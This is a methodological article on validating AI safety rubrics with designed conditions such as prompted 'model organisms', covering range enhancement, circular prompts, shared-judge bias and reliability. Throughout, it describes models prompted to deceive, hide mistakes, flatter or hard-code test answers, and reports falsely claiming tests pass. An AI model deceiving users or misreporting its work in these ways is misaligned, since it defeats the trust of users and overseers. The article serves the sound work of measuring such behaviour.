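# Validating AI safety rubrics with designed experimental conditions: statistical pitfalls and how to avoid them

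## What a rubric validation study does and what its correlation means

A safety rubric is a list of features to look for in an AI model's behavior, with a rule for turning what a reader finds into a score. Items might include "the model states something it has reason to think false" and "the model hides a mistake when the user asks about it". Developers and outside testers use rubrics to learn how models will behave in use. A rubric validation study checks whether the scores help predict that behavior.

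Researchers often validate a rubric with an experiment. They set up several conditions in which a model should behave differently, for instance by instructing it to be honest in one and deceptive in another. They score the transcript of each run with the rubric, measure how often the model actually deceived, and report the correlation between the scores and the deception rate. That correlation can reach 0.9 even when the rubric is nearly useless for telling two ordinary models apart.

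Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests with a scoring method). In 79% of them the main or only measure was a pass/fail rate, and only 38% explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or societal standard. Yu and colleagues describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem: benchmark makers reduce an abstract idea such as safety to a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number, and few calibrate that number against anything outside the test. A toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23 need not mean that users encounter half as much harm. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indicative. The counts cover all kinds of safety benchmarks, not just rubrics.

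### Rubrics and judges

Rubrics come from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of their use with language models, says that rubric items should be explicit and should not overlap, that their relation to one another should be stated, and that a reader should be able to verify each one separately. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for rubric scoring, calls a rubric analytic if its items are scored separately and holistic if it yields a single overall score. The statistical problems with rubric items arise only in analytic rubrics.

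Whoever applies the rubric is the judge. People can do it, but a study may involve hundreds of transcripts, so the judge is often another language model. It receives the transcript, the text of an item and instructions on how to answer, and it returns a verdict, say 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A weighted sum then combines the verdicts. In the notation of *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), slightly simplified:

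$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k$$

Here *v*ₖ is the verdict on item *k*, *K* is the number of items, and the weights *w*ₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. If there are 12 equally weighted items and the judge finds five of them in a transcript, the transcript scores 5/12, or 0.42. A higher score is worse if the items are warning signs.

If a judge scores all the rubric items in one call, its overall impression of the transcript may influence its scores on individual items. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *Autorubric* tries to reduce it by having the judge score each item in a separate call.

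The outcome is the behavior that the scores should predict, and a judge often measures that too. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool for testing how often a model shows a given behavior. A judge model rates each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and the main measure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher.

Papers on AI evaluation commonly call one line of a rubric a "criterion". In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, the criterion is the outcome. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives training grades and supervisor ratings as examples. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety rubric for mental-health chatbots, uses "criterion validity" for how far automated judges can replace clinicians, which makes the clinicians' ratings the criterion. A reader who sees "high criterion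 validity" therefore has to find out which of these the writer meant. Using the terms "rubric item" and "outcome" instead avoids the ambiguity.

### Why researchers build conditions

Nobody has ordinary models whose rate of deception is known, so a rubric can't be validated in the obvious way, by checking its scores against those rates. Gupta and colleagues name this as a key difficulty in interpreting their own results, since the true prevalence of a behavior in a given model is generally unknown. The problem is worse when the behavior is rare. If a model deceives once in a thousand runs, a batch of 50 transcripts will contain no deception about 95% of the time.

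Researchers create cases in which they know roughly what to expect, such as model organisms, which are models deliberately prompted or trained to show a known behavior. The simpler way to make one is to write a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Gupta and colleagues made ten, each with a different quirk, and collected 50 transcripts from each organism and 50 from the same model without the prompt. They hid the system prompt from the judge. The judge's scores distinguished the prompted model from the unprompted one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The team read those transcripts and found that the unprompted model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one, so the similar scores reflected the researchers' mistake about the baseline rather than a failure of the judge.

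Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to running a full rubric study in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five system prompts for emotional-support conversations, which told it to act as an ideal supporter, one that always refuses and refers the user elsewhere, a sycophant, a flat encyclopedia or a compulsive giver of advice. The same model then judged ten conversations per prompt on seven rubric items. The ideal supporter came first on all seven, which Huang and colleagues call "nearly tautological" because its prompt told it to maximize every item.

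Huang and colleagues put more weight on 16 predictions that one organism would outscore another on a specific item. Thirteen held. The three failures all involved the refuser, which scored 2.0 on restraint in giving advice although it was designed only to decline and redirect. They count these failures in the rubric's favor because its wording penalizes deflection. They may well be right, but they had not registered the predictions beforehand, and a prediction does not test the rubric if both success and failure count as support.

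### An invented study with a correlation of 0.9

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a made-up case. Every number in the following study is invented.

A researcher writes six system prompts for one model, ranging from strongly honest to strongly deceptive, and collects 50 transcripts under each. A single judge model marks every transcript on 12 rubric items, each a warning sign that is either present or absent. The same judge also marks three outcomes: whether the model gave a deceptive answer, whether it concealed a mistake, and whether it stuck to a false statement after the user challenged it. The researcher then averages the rubric scores for each prompt and compares these averages with the rates of deceptive answers.

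| Condition (system prompt) | Mean number of warning signs, of 12 | Transcripts with a deceptive answer, of 50 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, strongly honest | 1 | 2 | 4% |
| B, honest | 2 | 11 | 22% |
| C, mildly honest | 4 | 10 | 20% |
| D, mildly deceptive | 6 | 31 | 62% |
| E, deceptive | 8 | 23 | 46% |
| F, strongly deceptive | 9 | 43 | 86% |

Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is. The six rubric means average 5, and they differ from that average by 4, 3, 1, 1, 3 and 4. Squaring these differences and adding them gives 52. Dividing 52 by 5, one less than the number of conditions, gives a variance of 10.4. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 3.2 warning signs. If all six prompts had produced the same mean score, the variance would be zero and the correlation would be undefined.

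The correlation, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

If *x* is the rubric mean and *y* is the deception rate in percent, the numerator is 442 and the two sums in the denominator are 52 and 4,656, so *r* = 442/√(52 × 4,656) ≈ 0.90. The square of *r*, about 81% here, is the share of the variance in one measure that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for.

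This calculation uses only the six pairs of means. The correlation of 0.9 applies to these six conditions, and the same rubric could give a very different correlation for 20 models as their developers release them.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured. The rest is measurement error. A judge is unreliable if it finds three warning signs in a transcript on Monday and nine in the same transcript on Tuesday. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) distinguishes three forms of reliability: stability across repeated measurements, consistency across equivalent wordings, and agreement among items meant to measure the same thing.

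Random error lowers correlations, so a measure's correlation with an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. In Lin's example, a test with a reliability of 0.40 can show a correlation of at most √0.40 ≈ 0.63, even with a perfectly measured outcome. By the same rule, a genuine correlation of 0.9 requires condition means with a reliability of at least 0.81. The rule assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful when the same judge produced both.

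Reliability is much easier to demonstrate than validity, and reports tend to include plenty of evidence for it. *VERA-MH* reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who rated the same simulated conversations and 0.78 among judge models. Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between their labels and their best judge's scores, though they had refined the judge's instructions partly based on that model's mistakes.

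Figures like these show that different readers reach similar scores, but not what the scores measure. Lin gives the example of a fever thermometer in boiling water, which returns the same maximum reading every time. Two language-model judges can agree because both respond to length or format. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predictor using only the surface form of the texts reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public label sets.

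Rubric scores can fail to track correct results even when a careful human expert does the scoring. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological image analysis, an expert cell biologist labeled twenty runs item by item, and the resulting rubric scores correlated at −0.03 with whether the agent got the right result. Twenty runs is a small sample, and the rubric was designed to measure how traceable the work was, separately from its correctness.

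### Kinds of validity evidence

Validity is about whether a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) stresses that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. A rubric might be valid for the claim that a prompt made a model more deceptive, but not for the claim that one model will deceive users less than another. Three kinds of evidence matter most for rubrics, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of all three.

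A known-groups test checks whether an instrument separates groups that already differ or that differ by design. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a scale of attitudes toward the church, which Thurstone and Chave checked by comparing church members with people who did not attend. A rubric can be tested the same way, by checking whether a strongly deceptive prompt produces higher scores than a strongly honest one. Failure would be damaging, but success is only limited evidence of validity, because group membership is not the same thing as the trait being measured, just as church attendance is not the same thing as attitude. Cronbach and Meehl expected only a coarse match between groups and scores, and held that too close a match counts against a test, since real groups overlap. For example, they would have been suspicious of an intelligence-test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among elementary-school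 children.

Concurrent validity is the correlation between scores and an outcome measured at about the same time. For example, a researcher could score 200 transcripts from ordinary models, have someone else count the deceptive answers in the same transcripts, and correlate the scores with the counts.

Predictive validity requires an outcome that occurs after the scoring. For a rubric, the outcome should also be measured separately from the scores, in cases that were not used to build the rubric. For example, a study could score several models before release and then compare the scores with the rate of deception that auditors find in real use over the next three months. Most users of a safety rubric want this evidence. It is only as good as the outcome measure, and the National Academies volume treats the quality of that measure as more important than the strength of the correlation.

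The invented study is a known-groups test with an outcome attached. Its rubric scores and its deception rates come from the same transcripts, so it also has something of a concurrent study, and it contains no prediction at all. A reader who sees "*r* = 0.9" in an abstract will probably take it as predictive validity anyway. Several explanations could lie behind the number, and more than one may be true at once:

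- The rubric picks up something that really does go with deception, and it would rank ordinary models almost as well.
- The prompts tell the model to do more or less what the rubric items describe, so the scores register obedience to a prompt.
- The six prompts push the scores much further apart than they lie in the ordinary range, meaning among the models on which people will use the rubric, and the extra spread has raised the correlation (range enhancement).
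- Six pairs of means are so few that a much weaker relation could produce a 0.9 by luck.
- The same judge scored the rubric and the outcome, so its leanings entered both (shared-judge variance).
- The researcher had 12 items and three outcomes to choose from, and the headline is the combination that came out best.

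## Choosing the conditions and stating what they can prove

A researcher who reports a correlation of 0.9 across six system prompts may be making any of three claims about the rubric. The weakest is that transcripts from a model instructed to deceive score higher than transcripts from the same model instructed to be honest. A stronger claim is that each item ranks the conditions correctly, so that a model prompted to hide its mistakes scores high on the item about hidden mistakes but not on the item about flattery. The strongest claim is that the scores predict behavior in models that nobody has prompted to misbehave.

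Two conditions and enough transcripts can show that a rubric separates the conditions. Showing that it orders conditions correctly requires several conditions that differ on different items, and predictions that the researcher writes down before running the study. Showing that it predicts an outcome requires ordinary models and a separate measurement of that outcome; adding more prompted conditions does not help. The invented study supports separation, but it gives almost no information about individual items because the researcher averaged all 12 before comparing conditions.

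### What a known-groups test is good for

Known-groups tests are useful mainly because a failure is informative. If a rubric's scores don't rise when a model is told to deceive, they are unlikely to detect the much smaller difference between two released models. A pass is less informative, because a poor rubric can pass too. Suppose, for illustration, that a good rubric passes 95% of the time and a poor one 70%, and that a researcher initially considers the two equally likely. A pass raises the probability that the rubric is good from 50% to 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%.

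The test is also cheap. Huang and colleagues spent $1.47 on a five-organism test of an emotional-support rubric. A test this small can catch crude faults, such as an item that a judge scores backwards. Their project had such an item, which rated how badly a chatbot contradicts its own persona. GPT-5.4's scores on it correlated at −0.375 with the main judge's. Having GPT-5.4 score one steady and one erratic persona would probably have exposed the problem.

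Researchers should diagnose a failed test before discarding the rubric, because the model may have ignored the prompt or the baseline may already show the behavior. In the Bloom test, Gupta and colleagues separated nine of ten prompted organisms from their baselines. The exception was self-promotion, which the baseline already showed.

The other quirks included flattery, emotional bonding with users and hard-coding answers to software tests. Gupta and colleagues ran every comparison both with and without example transcripts of the quirk, and the examples made no noticeable difference. They generated three suites of 50 transcripts for each arm, 6,000 in all. They hid the system prompt from both the judge and the model that played the user.

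Gupta and colleagues diagnosed the self-promotion failure by reading transcripts, and their diagnosis seems right. But apart from the 40 transcripts they labeled by hand to check the judge, they describe reading transcripts only for self-promotion. A judge can separate two conditions for a bad reason, such as the organism writing longer replies, and nobody will notice unless someone also reads transcripts from the comparisons that came out as hoped.

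Their choice of baseline also made the models with quirks easier to separate from the baseline. They used Claude Sonnet 4, but switched to Sonnet 3.7 when they knew Sonnet 4 already showed the quirk. This makes sense for testing whether the judge can detect a quirk at all, but someone who wants to measure flattery in Sonnet 4 can't swap it for a model that flatters less.

The groups overlapped even where the test succeeded. According to a second model's summaries of the judge's findings, only 24% of the transcripts from the "contextual optimism" organism scored 7 or higher, while 60% scored 3 or lower. The unprompted model showed concerning levels of emotional bonding in 40% of its conversations. So the nine successes are differences in rates, and they don't show that a judge could tell whether one unfamiliar model has the quirk.

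The size of the gap also depended on which model played the user. One organism was supposed to grow peppier as a conversation went on. Its average score was about 1 point above the baseline's when GPT-5 played the user, and about 6 points above when other models did. A report should therefore name the model that played the user, since that model is part of the condition along with the system prompt.

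### Whether the items measure different things

Huang and colleagues tested the claim that their rubric orders the conditions correctly on each item. The ideal supporter was bound to come first, so the evidence that matters is their 16 finer predictions. Three of these failed, and they interpreted the failures as support for the rubric, arguing that its wording penalizes deflection. They arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results, so it should be tested separately.

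The refuser answered every message with a three-sentence template that pointed the user to crisis lines. It scored 2.0 out of 10 on restraint in giving advice and 2.1 on safety. Huang and colleagues had expected high scores on both, because it gave no advice and always named somewhere to get help.

The explanation holds up well for the safety item. The judge's instructions reserve the lowest score for a reply that turns to referral so fast that it reads as deflection, which is what the refuser does, so the prediction was based on a mistake about the rubric's wording. The restraint item has no such clause. Its lowest score is for offering solutions when the user is clearly venting, and the refuser offered none, unless a referral counts as one.

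The sycophant is a bigger problem for their reading. Its prompt demanded advice on every turn and no restraint, yet it scored 7.0 on restraint. Four of the organisms can be arranged by whether they were warm and whether they gave advice:

| Score on restraint in giving advice | Gives no advice, or little | Gives advice on every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Ideal supporter, 9.7 | Sycophant, 7.0 |
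| Not warm | Refuser, 2.0 | Advice-giver, 2.4 |

The two warm organisms average 8.35 and the other two 2.2, a difference of about 6 points. The two that held back advice average 5.85 and the two that gave it 4.7, a difference of about 1 point. The "advice restraint" score therefore changed about five times as much with warmth as with advice. This comparison is rough because the advice-giver was less cold than the refuser and the sycophant may not have followed its prompt. Gentle advice given after real acknowledgment also earns credit on this item, which could explain part of the 7.0. Still, a user who took a high score to mean that a model holds back advice could easily be wrong.

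A judge that formed one overall impression of each organism would have done about as well on the 16 predictions. A single ranking, from best to worst, of ideal supporter, sycophant, advice-giver, encyclopedia and refuser reproduces every successful prediction for which Huang and colleagues give the scores, and it also fits the three failures. They argue that the successes show the rubric picks up more than general goodness, but these orderings can't establish that.

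There is some evidence that the judge rated the items separately. It gave the encyclopedia 8.5 on safety but only 2.4 on naming the user's emotions accurately, though the safety score was probably raised by a rule that sets the item to 10 when a scenario involves no crisis. A sharper check would use an item on which a bad organism ought to do well. For example, the refuser kept repeating a template, so it should score high on the rubric's item for a stable persona. A high score there would suggest that the judge rated the items separately, and a low one would suggest a halo effect.

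So the five organisms are good evidence of separation but weak evidence that the items measure different things. They provide no evidence of how the rubric performs on ordinary conversations, where it agreed only modestly with human ratings.

### Prompts written from the rubric

A design is circular when the researcher builds the conditions from the rubric's own wording and then treats the resulting scores as evidence for the rubric. Suppose a rubric contains the item "the model hides a mistake when the user asks about it", and the researcher writes a system prompt that says "if you make a mistake, hide it when the user asks". The score on that item will rise if the model follows the instruction and the judge recognizes the behavior. That rise is weak evidence that the item is a good sign of deception in a model that received no such instruction.

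In the Bloom test, Gupta and colleagues directed each model organism with the same behavior description they used to generate the test scenarios. The result shows that their pipeline can find a behavior when a model acts out its description, but not whether the description of flattery covers the ways unmodified models flatter people.

A circular result can look impressive, as a study from outside AI safety shows. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) used language models to write business scenarios at three levels of complexity, then scored 4,238 of them with a fixed formula that adds up features such as the number of distinct steps, conflicting demands and uncertainty. The simple scenarios averaged 16.5, the moderate ones 30.0 and the complex ones 43.5. The intended level accounted for 58.7% of the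 variance in scores, a very large effect by the usual standards.

Doleh and colleagues say that this comparison avoids circularity because they grouped the scenarios by the level named in the generation prompt, not by score. That removes one kind of circularity, but the prompt also specified how many data elements to include and how many analytical steps to show, and included an instruction to check those counts before answering. The formula then gave points for steps and size. The pipeline also rejected any scenario whose score fell two levels away from the intended one, so the worst misses never reached the analysis. The rejection log records 98 such mismatches for one generator, Llama 4 Maverick.

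Two other results in the study show how little the separation proves. First, the complexity score correlated at 0.91 with word count, so length accounts for about 83% of its variance, well above the 59% for the intended level. Within each level, the correlation was still 0.73 to 0.88. Second, the formula's cutoff for "complex" is 50, so the average scenario written to be complex counts as moderate. A score can differ greatly between groups and still classify individual cases poorly. Doleh and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on length and that they did not compare it with human ratings of difficulty.

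A researcher can reduce circularity by having someone who has never seen the rubric write the prompts from a plain description of the outcome. The researcher can also give the model a reason to deceive, such as a sales target it can't honestly meet, and let it choose how. Neither approach guarantees that the conditions differ only in the intended way, so it helps to check whether trivial features also distinguish them.

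Chen and colleagues ran such a check on 5,078 pairs of texts, labeled by the condition that produced each text. A predictor that used only surface form, such as length, punctuation and formatting, matched the label in 99.6% of pairs. Even a rubric that separated those conditions perfectly would have given almost no evidence that it measured more than surface form. Researchers can run the same check on a rubric study in an afternoon by fitting a simple predictor on length and formatting and seeing whether it identifies the condition as well as the rubric does.

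### The prompt as a common cause

Even with independent wording, a prompt can raise the rubric score and the deception rate through separate instructions. For example, a prompt might say "be vague, never apologize, and mislead the user about the test results". The first two instructions produce warning signs, and the third produces deception. Scores and deception will rise together across prompts of this kind even if vagueness and deception are unrelated in ordinary models, where a vague answer may just be a careful one.

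The invented study shows what this does to the numbers. Number its six prompts from 1, strongly honest, to 6, strongly deceptive, and call that number *z*. If the prompt is the only thing that connects the rubric score *x* with the deception rate *y*, and the relations are straight lines, then

$$r_{xy} = r_{xz} \times r_{yz}$$

The six rubric means correlate with *z* at 0.99, and the six deception rates at 0.92. Multiplying the two gives 0.91, and the study reported a correlation of 0.90 between rubric means and deception rates, so the strength of the prompt accounts for the entire correlation.

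This doesn't show that the rubric is worthless, because the same numbers could arise if the prompts made the model more inclined to deceive and the rubric measured that inclination very well. The six averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they give a slight hint that the scores reflect the instructions more than the model's conduct. The mean score follows the order of the prompts perfectly, even from prompt D to prompt E, where it rises from 6 to 8 while the rate of deceptive answers falls from 62% to 46%. With 50 transcripts per prompt, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

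Comparing transcripts within a single condition is more useful because the prompt is constant. Under prompt D, the model deceived in 31 of 50 transcripts, and the average transcript had 6 warning signs. If the 31 deceptive transcripts averaged 7 warning signs and the other 19 about 4.4, the rubric scores would reflect a difference that the prompt can't explain. If both groups averaged 6, the scores would reflect only the prompt. The researcher already has the data for this comparison, but it is only reliable if different judges scored the warning signs and the deception.

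### Conditions that can tell the explanations apart

When a common cause could affect both a rubric item and the outcome, the most direct remedy is to vary the two separately. For an item on vagueness, the researcher would write one prompt that makes a model vague but truthful and another that makes it lie in plain, specific language. The vague, truthful model should score high on the vagueness item and low on deception. If its total rubric score matches the lying model's, the total can't be a measure of deception, even if it correlated with deception across the original six prompts.

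Conditions designed to change a single item also test whether the judge scores the items separately. If a prompt makes a model flatter the user and changes nothing else, the flattery score should rise and the other 11 scores should stay the same. In practice some of the others will change, because a flattering model may also hide bad news, so the researcher needs to write down in advance which scores should change and roughly by how much. Huang and colleagues could have settled the question of the restraint item this way, using a warm model and a cold one that both give no advice, and a second warm and cold pair that both give plenty.

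Graded strengths can reveal a rubric that responds only to blatant cases, which a comparison of "always deceive" with "never deceive" can't. If five steps between the extremes produced average scores of 1, 1, 1, 8 and 9, for example, the rubric would be failing to distinguish levels in the range where most ordinary models probably fall. The middle steps need more transcripts than the ends for the same precision. With 50 transcripts, a deception rate of 4% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and a rate of 50% has one of about 7. When Gupta and colleagues repeated each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times, scores varied most in the scenarios with middling averages, where small differences in the conversation could tip the model either way. Graded strengths alone don't solve the problem of the common cause, since all the steps vary the same factor.

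#### Honest look-alikes and harmless changes

A rubric should also be tested in conditions where it shouldn't flag anything. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Bloom, argue in *Position* that much research on deception and similar failures lacks such controls. They built honest situations that look deceptive. "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" is a lie if a student makes it up for a teacher, but not if an actor says it while rehearsing a scene.

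Two existing deception probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, were tested on these cases. When the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of wrong answers only or reciting a line, the probes flagged 87% to 100% of the honest responses as deceptive. When it was translating or paraphrasing someone else's lie, they flagged fewer than 36%. These rates don't carry over to rubrics, but a rubric item such as "the model states something it has reason to think false" could easily fail in the same way. A study that compares only liars with truth-tellers would not detect this.

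Fine-tuned organisms, which researchers make by further training instead of prompting, need a control for the training itself. Earlier work found that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues asked how much misbehavior training on something odd but harmless would cause.

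Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art, music and color, and another on 200 ordinary, correct answers that mentioned manure, stool samples and the like. Each model then gave 150 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, and a judge model scored the answers for coherence and alignment with human values. By those scores, 54 of the first model's 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.88%), as were 47 of the second model's 1,039 (4.52%). An earlier study reported 4.01% for a model trained on deliberately harmful code.

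A researcher who saw only the 4.01% rate might well have attributed all of it to the harmful code. The comparison across studies is only approximate because these rates depend heavily on the judge. For the same answers from the model with unpopular tastes, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and the treatment of borderline scores. The same judge therefore has to score both the harmless control and the condition of interest, using the same cutoff. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues leave open why harmless training had this effect. It might have weakened the model's safety training or made the model less capable.

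Prompted conditions can have a harmless control too. The researcher could tell the model to talk like a ship's captain, or to answer everything in exactly four sentences. If warning signs rise as much under such a prompt as under one that asks for mild deception, the rubric is picking up unusual behavior rather than deception.

#### Minimal edits

The tightest control comes from editing transcripts directly instead of generating them with a model. The researcher changes a few words in one copy of a transcript so that the correct verdict on one rubric item changes, then makes an edit of similar size in another copy that should not affect any verdict. A good judge changes its verdict only after the first edit. Both edits are necessary because a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass the second test, and a judge that reacts to any edit would pass the first.

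Chen and colleagues applied this to seven judge models, which had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits made the claim broader, for example by turning "some" into "most". Others made it firmer by deleting a hedge or a stated condition. The harmless edits changed the formatting, register or order of clauses. Three people decided which edits mattered, because using a model would have meant testing the judge models against another model's judgment. They labeled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which version was the original, and confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim.

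Their labels also showed that some of the supposedly harmless edits changed the meaning. To lengthen sentences, the generating model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, the annotators judged that 67% had changed the claim. Filtering out such phrases reduced that to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed so often about longer versions that Chen and colleagues dropped those edits. They kept only 96 of the 190 supposedly harmless edits. A test that compares a transcript with a wordier version of it is likely to have the same problem.

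Each judge's cutoff was set so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56.1% of the edits that mattered. On average, judges caught 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier such as "some" or "most", but only 21.0% of those that deleted a hedge. That last figure is worrying for a safety rubric because deleting one word, as in changing "the tests probably pass" to "the tests pass", may be all that makes a report deceptive.

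The same approach works on the transcripts from a rubric study. For example, if a coding model reports that three tests failed, a researcher can edit the report to say that they all passed. The item on false statements should change from absent to present, while the item on flattery should stay the same. Reformatting the original report as a bulleted list should not change any item. A few dozen such pairs per item, with people deciding what each edit changes, would show whether the judge applies the items as written. They can't show whether the items predict a model's behavior, because no model produced the edited text.

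## How extreme conditions raise the correlation

Even if the six prompts in the invented study changed only the model's inclination to deceive, and the judge applied each item as written, the correlation of 0.9 would still depend on how far apart the researcher set the prompts. Milder prompts would have produced a lower correlation with the same rubric and judge.

College admissions tests show this effect in the opposite direction. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses a data set of 668 people who took two American admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores correlate at 0.66, but among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the correlation is only 0.43. Leaving out the lower scorers removes much of the variation in SAT scores, but two students with the same SAT score still differ on the ACT about as much as before. Statisticians call this range restriction.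 A study built from extreme prompts increases the variation instead, which raises the correlation.

### The range formula

Assume that the outcome follows a straight line in the rubric score, with some scatter around it:

$$y = a + bx + e$$

The slope *b* is the change in the outcome for each additional warning sign. The residual *e* is whatever the score doesn't predict. If σ is the standard deviation of rubric scores in the ordinary range and σₑ is the standard deviation of the residuals, the line accounts for a variance of *b*²σ² and the residuals for σₑ². The squared correlation is the line's share of the total:

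$$r^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma^2}{b^2\sigma^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Now suppose the researcher picks cases by their rubric scores alone and takes more than usual from both ends. The slope and the scatter around the line stay the same. Only the spread of the scores changes, from σ to *u*σ, where *u* is the spread ratio. The line now accounts for *u*² times as much variance as before, while the residual variance is unchanged. Putting *u*σ in place of σ and simplifying gives

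$$r_{study} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If a rubric's correlation with the outcome is 0.30 among ordinary models, its correlation in a study with *u* = 3 is 0.9/√(0.91 + 0.81) = 0.69. The rubric accounts for 9% of the variance in the outcome among ordinary models and 47% in the study. With *u* = 4, a correlation of 0.20 among ordinary models becomes 0.63.

| Correlation in the ordinary range | *u* = 1.5 | *u* = 2 | *u* = 3 | *u* = 4 |
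|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Extra spread can exaggerate an existing correlation, but if the ordinary correlation is zero, the study correlation is also zero, however large *u* is.

We can check the formula against the admissions data. For students above 1200, the spread ratio was 0.51, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41. The actual correlation was 0.43.

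Solving for *r* instead turns a study correlation into an estimate for the ordinary range:

$$r = \frac{r_{study}}{\sqrt{r_{study}^2 + u^2(1 - r_{study}^2)}}$$

In the invented study, the six average rubric scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 warning signs. Suppose the researcher also scores 20 released models, with 50 transcripts each, and their averages have a standard deviation of 0.8. Then *u* = 3.2/0.8 = 4, and the correlation shrinks from 0.90 to 0.46. It would shrink to 0.72 if *u* were 2, and to 0.38 if *u* were 5. The scores for the released models also have to be averages over 50 transcripts, because single transcripts vary more than averages do.

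The simplest version of the correction in *Direct Selection* misprints 1/*u*² as 1/*u*. With *u* = 4, the printed formula reduces a correlation of 0.90 to 0.36 instead of 0.46.

### How designed prompts break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line, that the scatter around the line is equally wide everywhere, and that the study changed the spread of the outcome only by changing the spread of the score. Designed prompts can violate all three assumptions at once.

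A deception rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so its relation to the rubric score usually flattens at both ends. Suppose the rate follows an S-shaped curve that gives 0.7% at 1 warning sign, 4.7% at 3, 50% at 6 and 99.3% at 11. A study with one prompt at 1 warning sign and another at 11 would give a slope of about 10 percentage points per warning sign. If ordinary models score between 1 and 3, their actual slope is about 2 points, so the study overstates it fivefold. If they scored between 5 and 7, their slope would be about 23 points, and the study would understate it.

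When outcomes are saturated, a high positive correlation can even hide a negative relation within each group of prompts. Suppose three honest prompts average 1, 2 and 3 warning signs and produce deception rates of 4%, 2% and 0%, while three deceptive prompts average 9, 10 and 11 warning signs and produce rates of 100%, 98% and 96%. Within each group, prompts with more warning signs produce less deception. The correlation across all six prompts is still 0.97, because the differences between the groups are much larger than the differences within them.

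The scatter is rarely equal either. Huang and colleagues had judge models from five families score the same emotional-support conversations. The judges' scores had an average standard deviation of 1.15 points on items that the main judge scored 8 or higher and 2.32 on items it scored below 4, though only 62 scores fell in the lower group. Gupta and colleagues had judges score each Bloom transcript five times. GPT-5's scores varied more for transcripts with higher averages, while the Claude judges almost never changed their scores. A study that includes many bad conversations can therefore have more scatter than ordinary use would, which lowers its correlation and partly offsets the effect of the extra spread.

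These violations can make the corrected correlation too high or too low. In the invented study, the deception rate rose by 8.5 percentage points per warning sign, and the residuals had a standard deviation of about 13 points. The corrected correlation of 0.46 is right only if both numbers also hold for ordinary models. If the residuals for ordinary models had a standard deviation of only 5 points, because most of these models rarely deceive, the correlation among them would be 0.81. With those smaller residuals and a slope one-fifth as steep, it would be 0.26.

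The formula's hardest assumption to defend is that the researcher selects existing cases by their scores. A prompt creates new cases, and it can change the deception rate directly as well as the score. Suppose the score and the outcome are unrelated among ordinary models, and both are normally distributed with equal standard deviations. If a researcher selects cases by the sum of the two so that the sum's standard deviation doubles, the score and the outcome correlate at 0.60, while the score's standard deviation rises only 1.58-fold. Running the formula backward then gives a correlation of 0.43, but the true correlation is zero. A prompt that asks for vagueness and for lies in separate sentences has much the same effect.

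Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, found an equally large error with simulated job applicants. Two hiring tests correlated at 0.50 among all applicants. Among the half with the highest combined scores, the correlation was 0.05, because someone with a low score on one test could make that half only with a high score on the other. The correction for selection on a single test raised this to only 0.07. Correcting for selection on the combined score recovered 0.50. In a rubric study, nobody knows the equivalent of the combined score, so the researcher can't make that correction.

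### When extreme groups are useful

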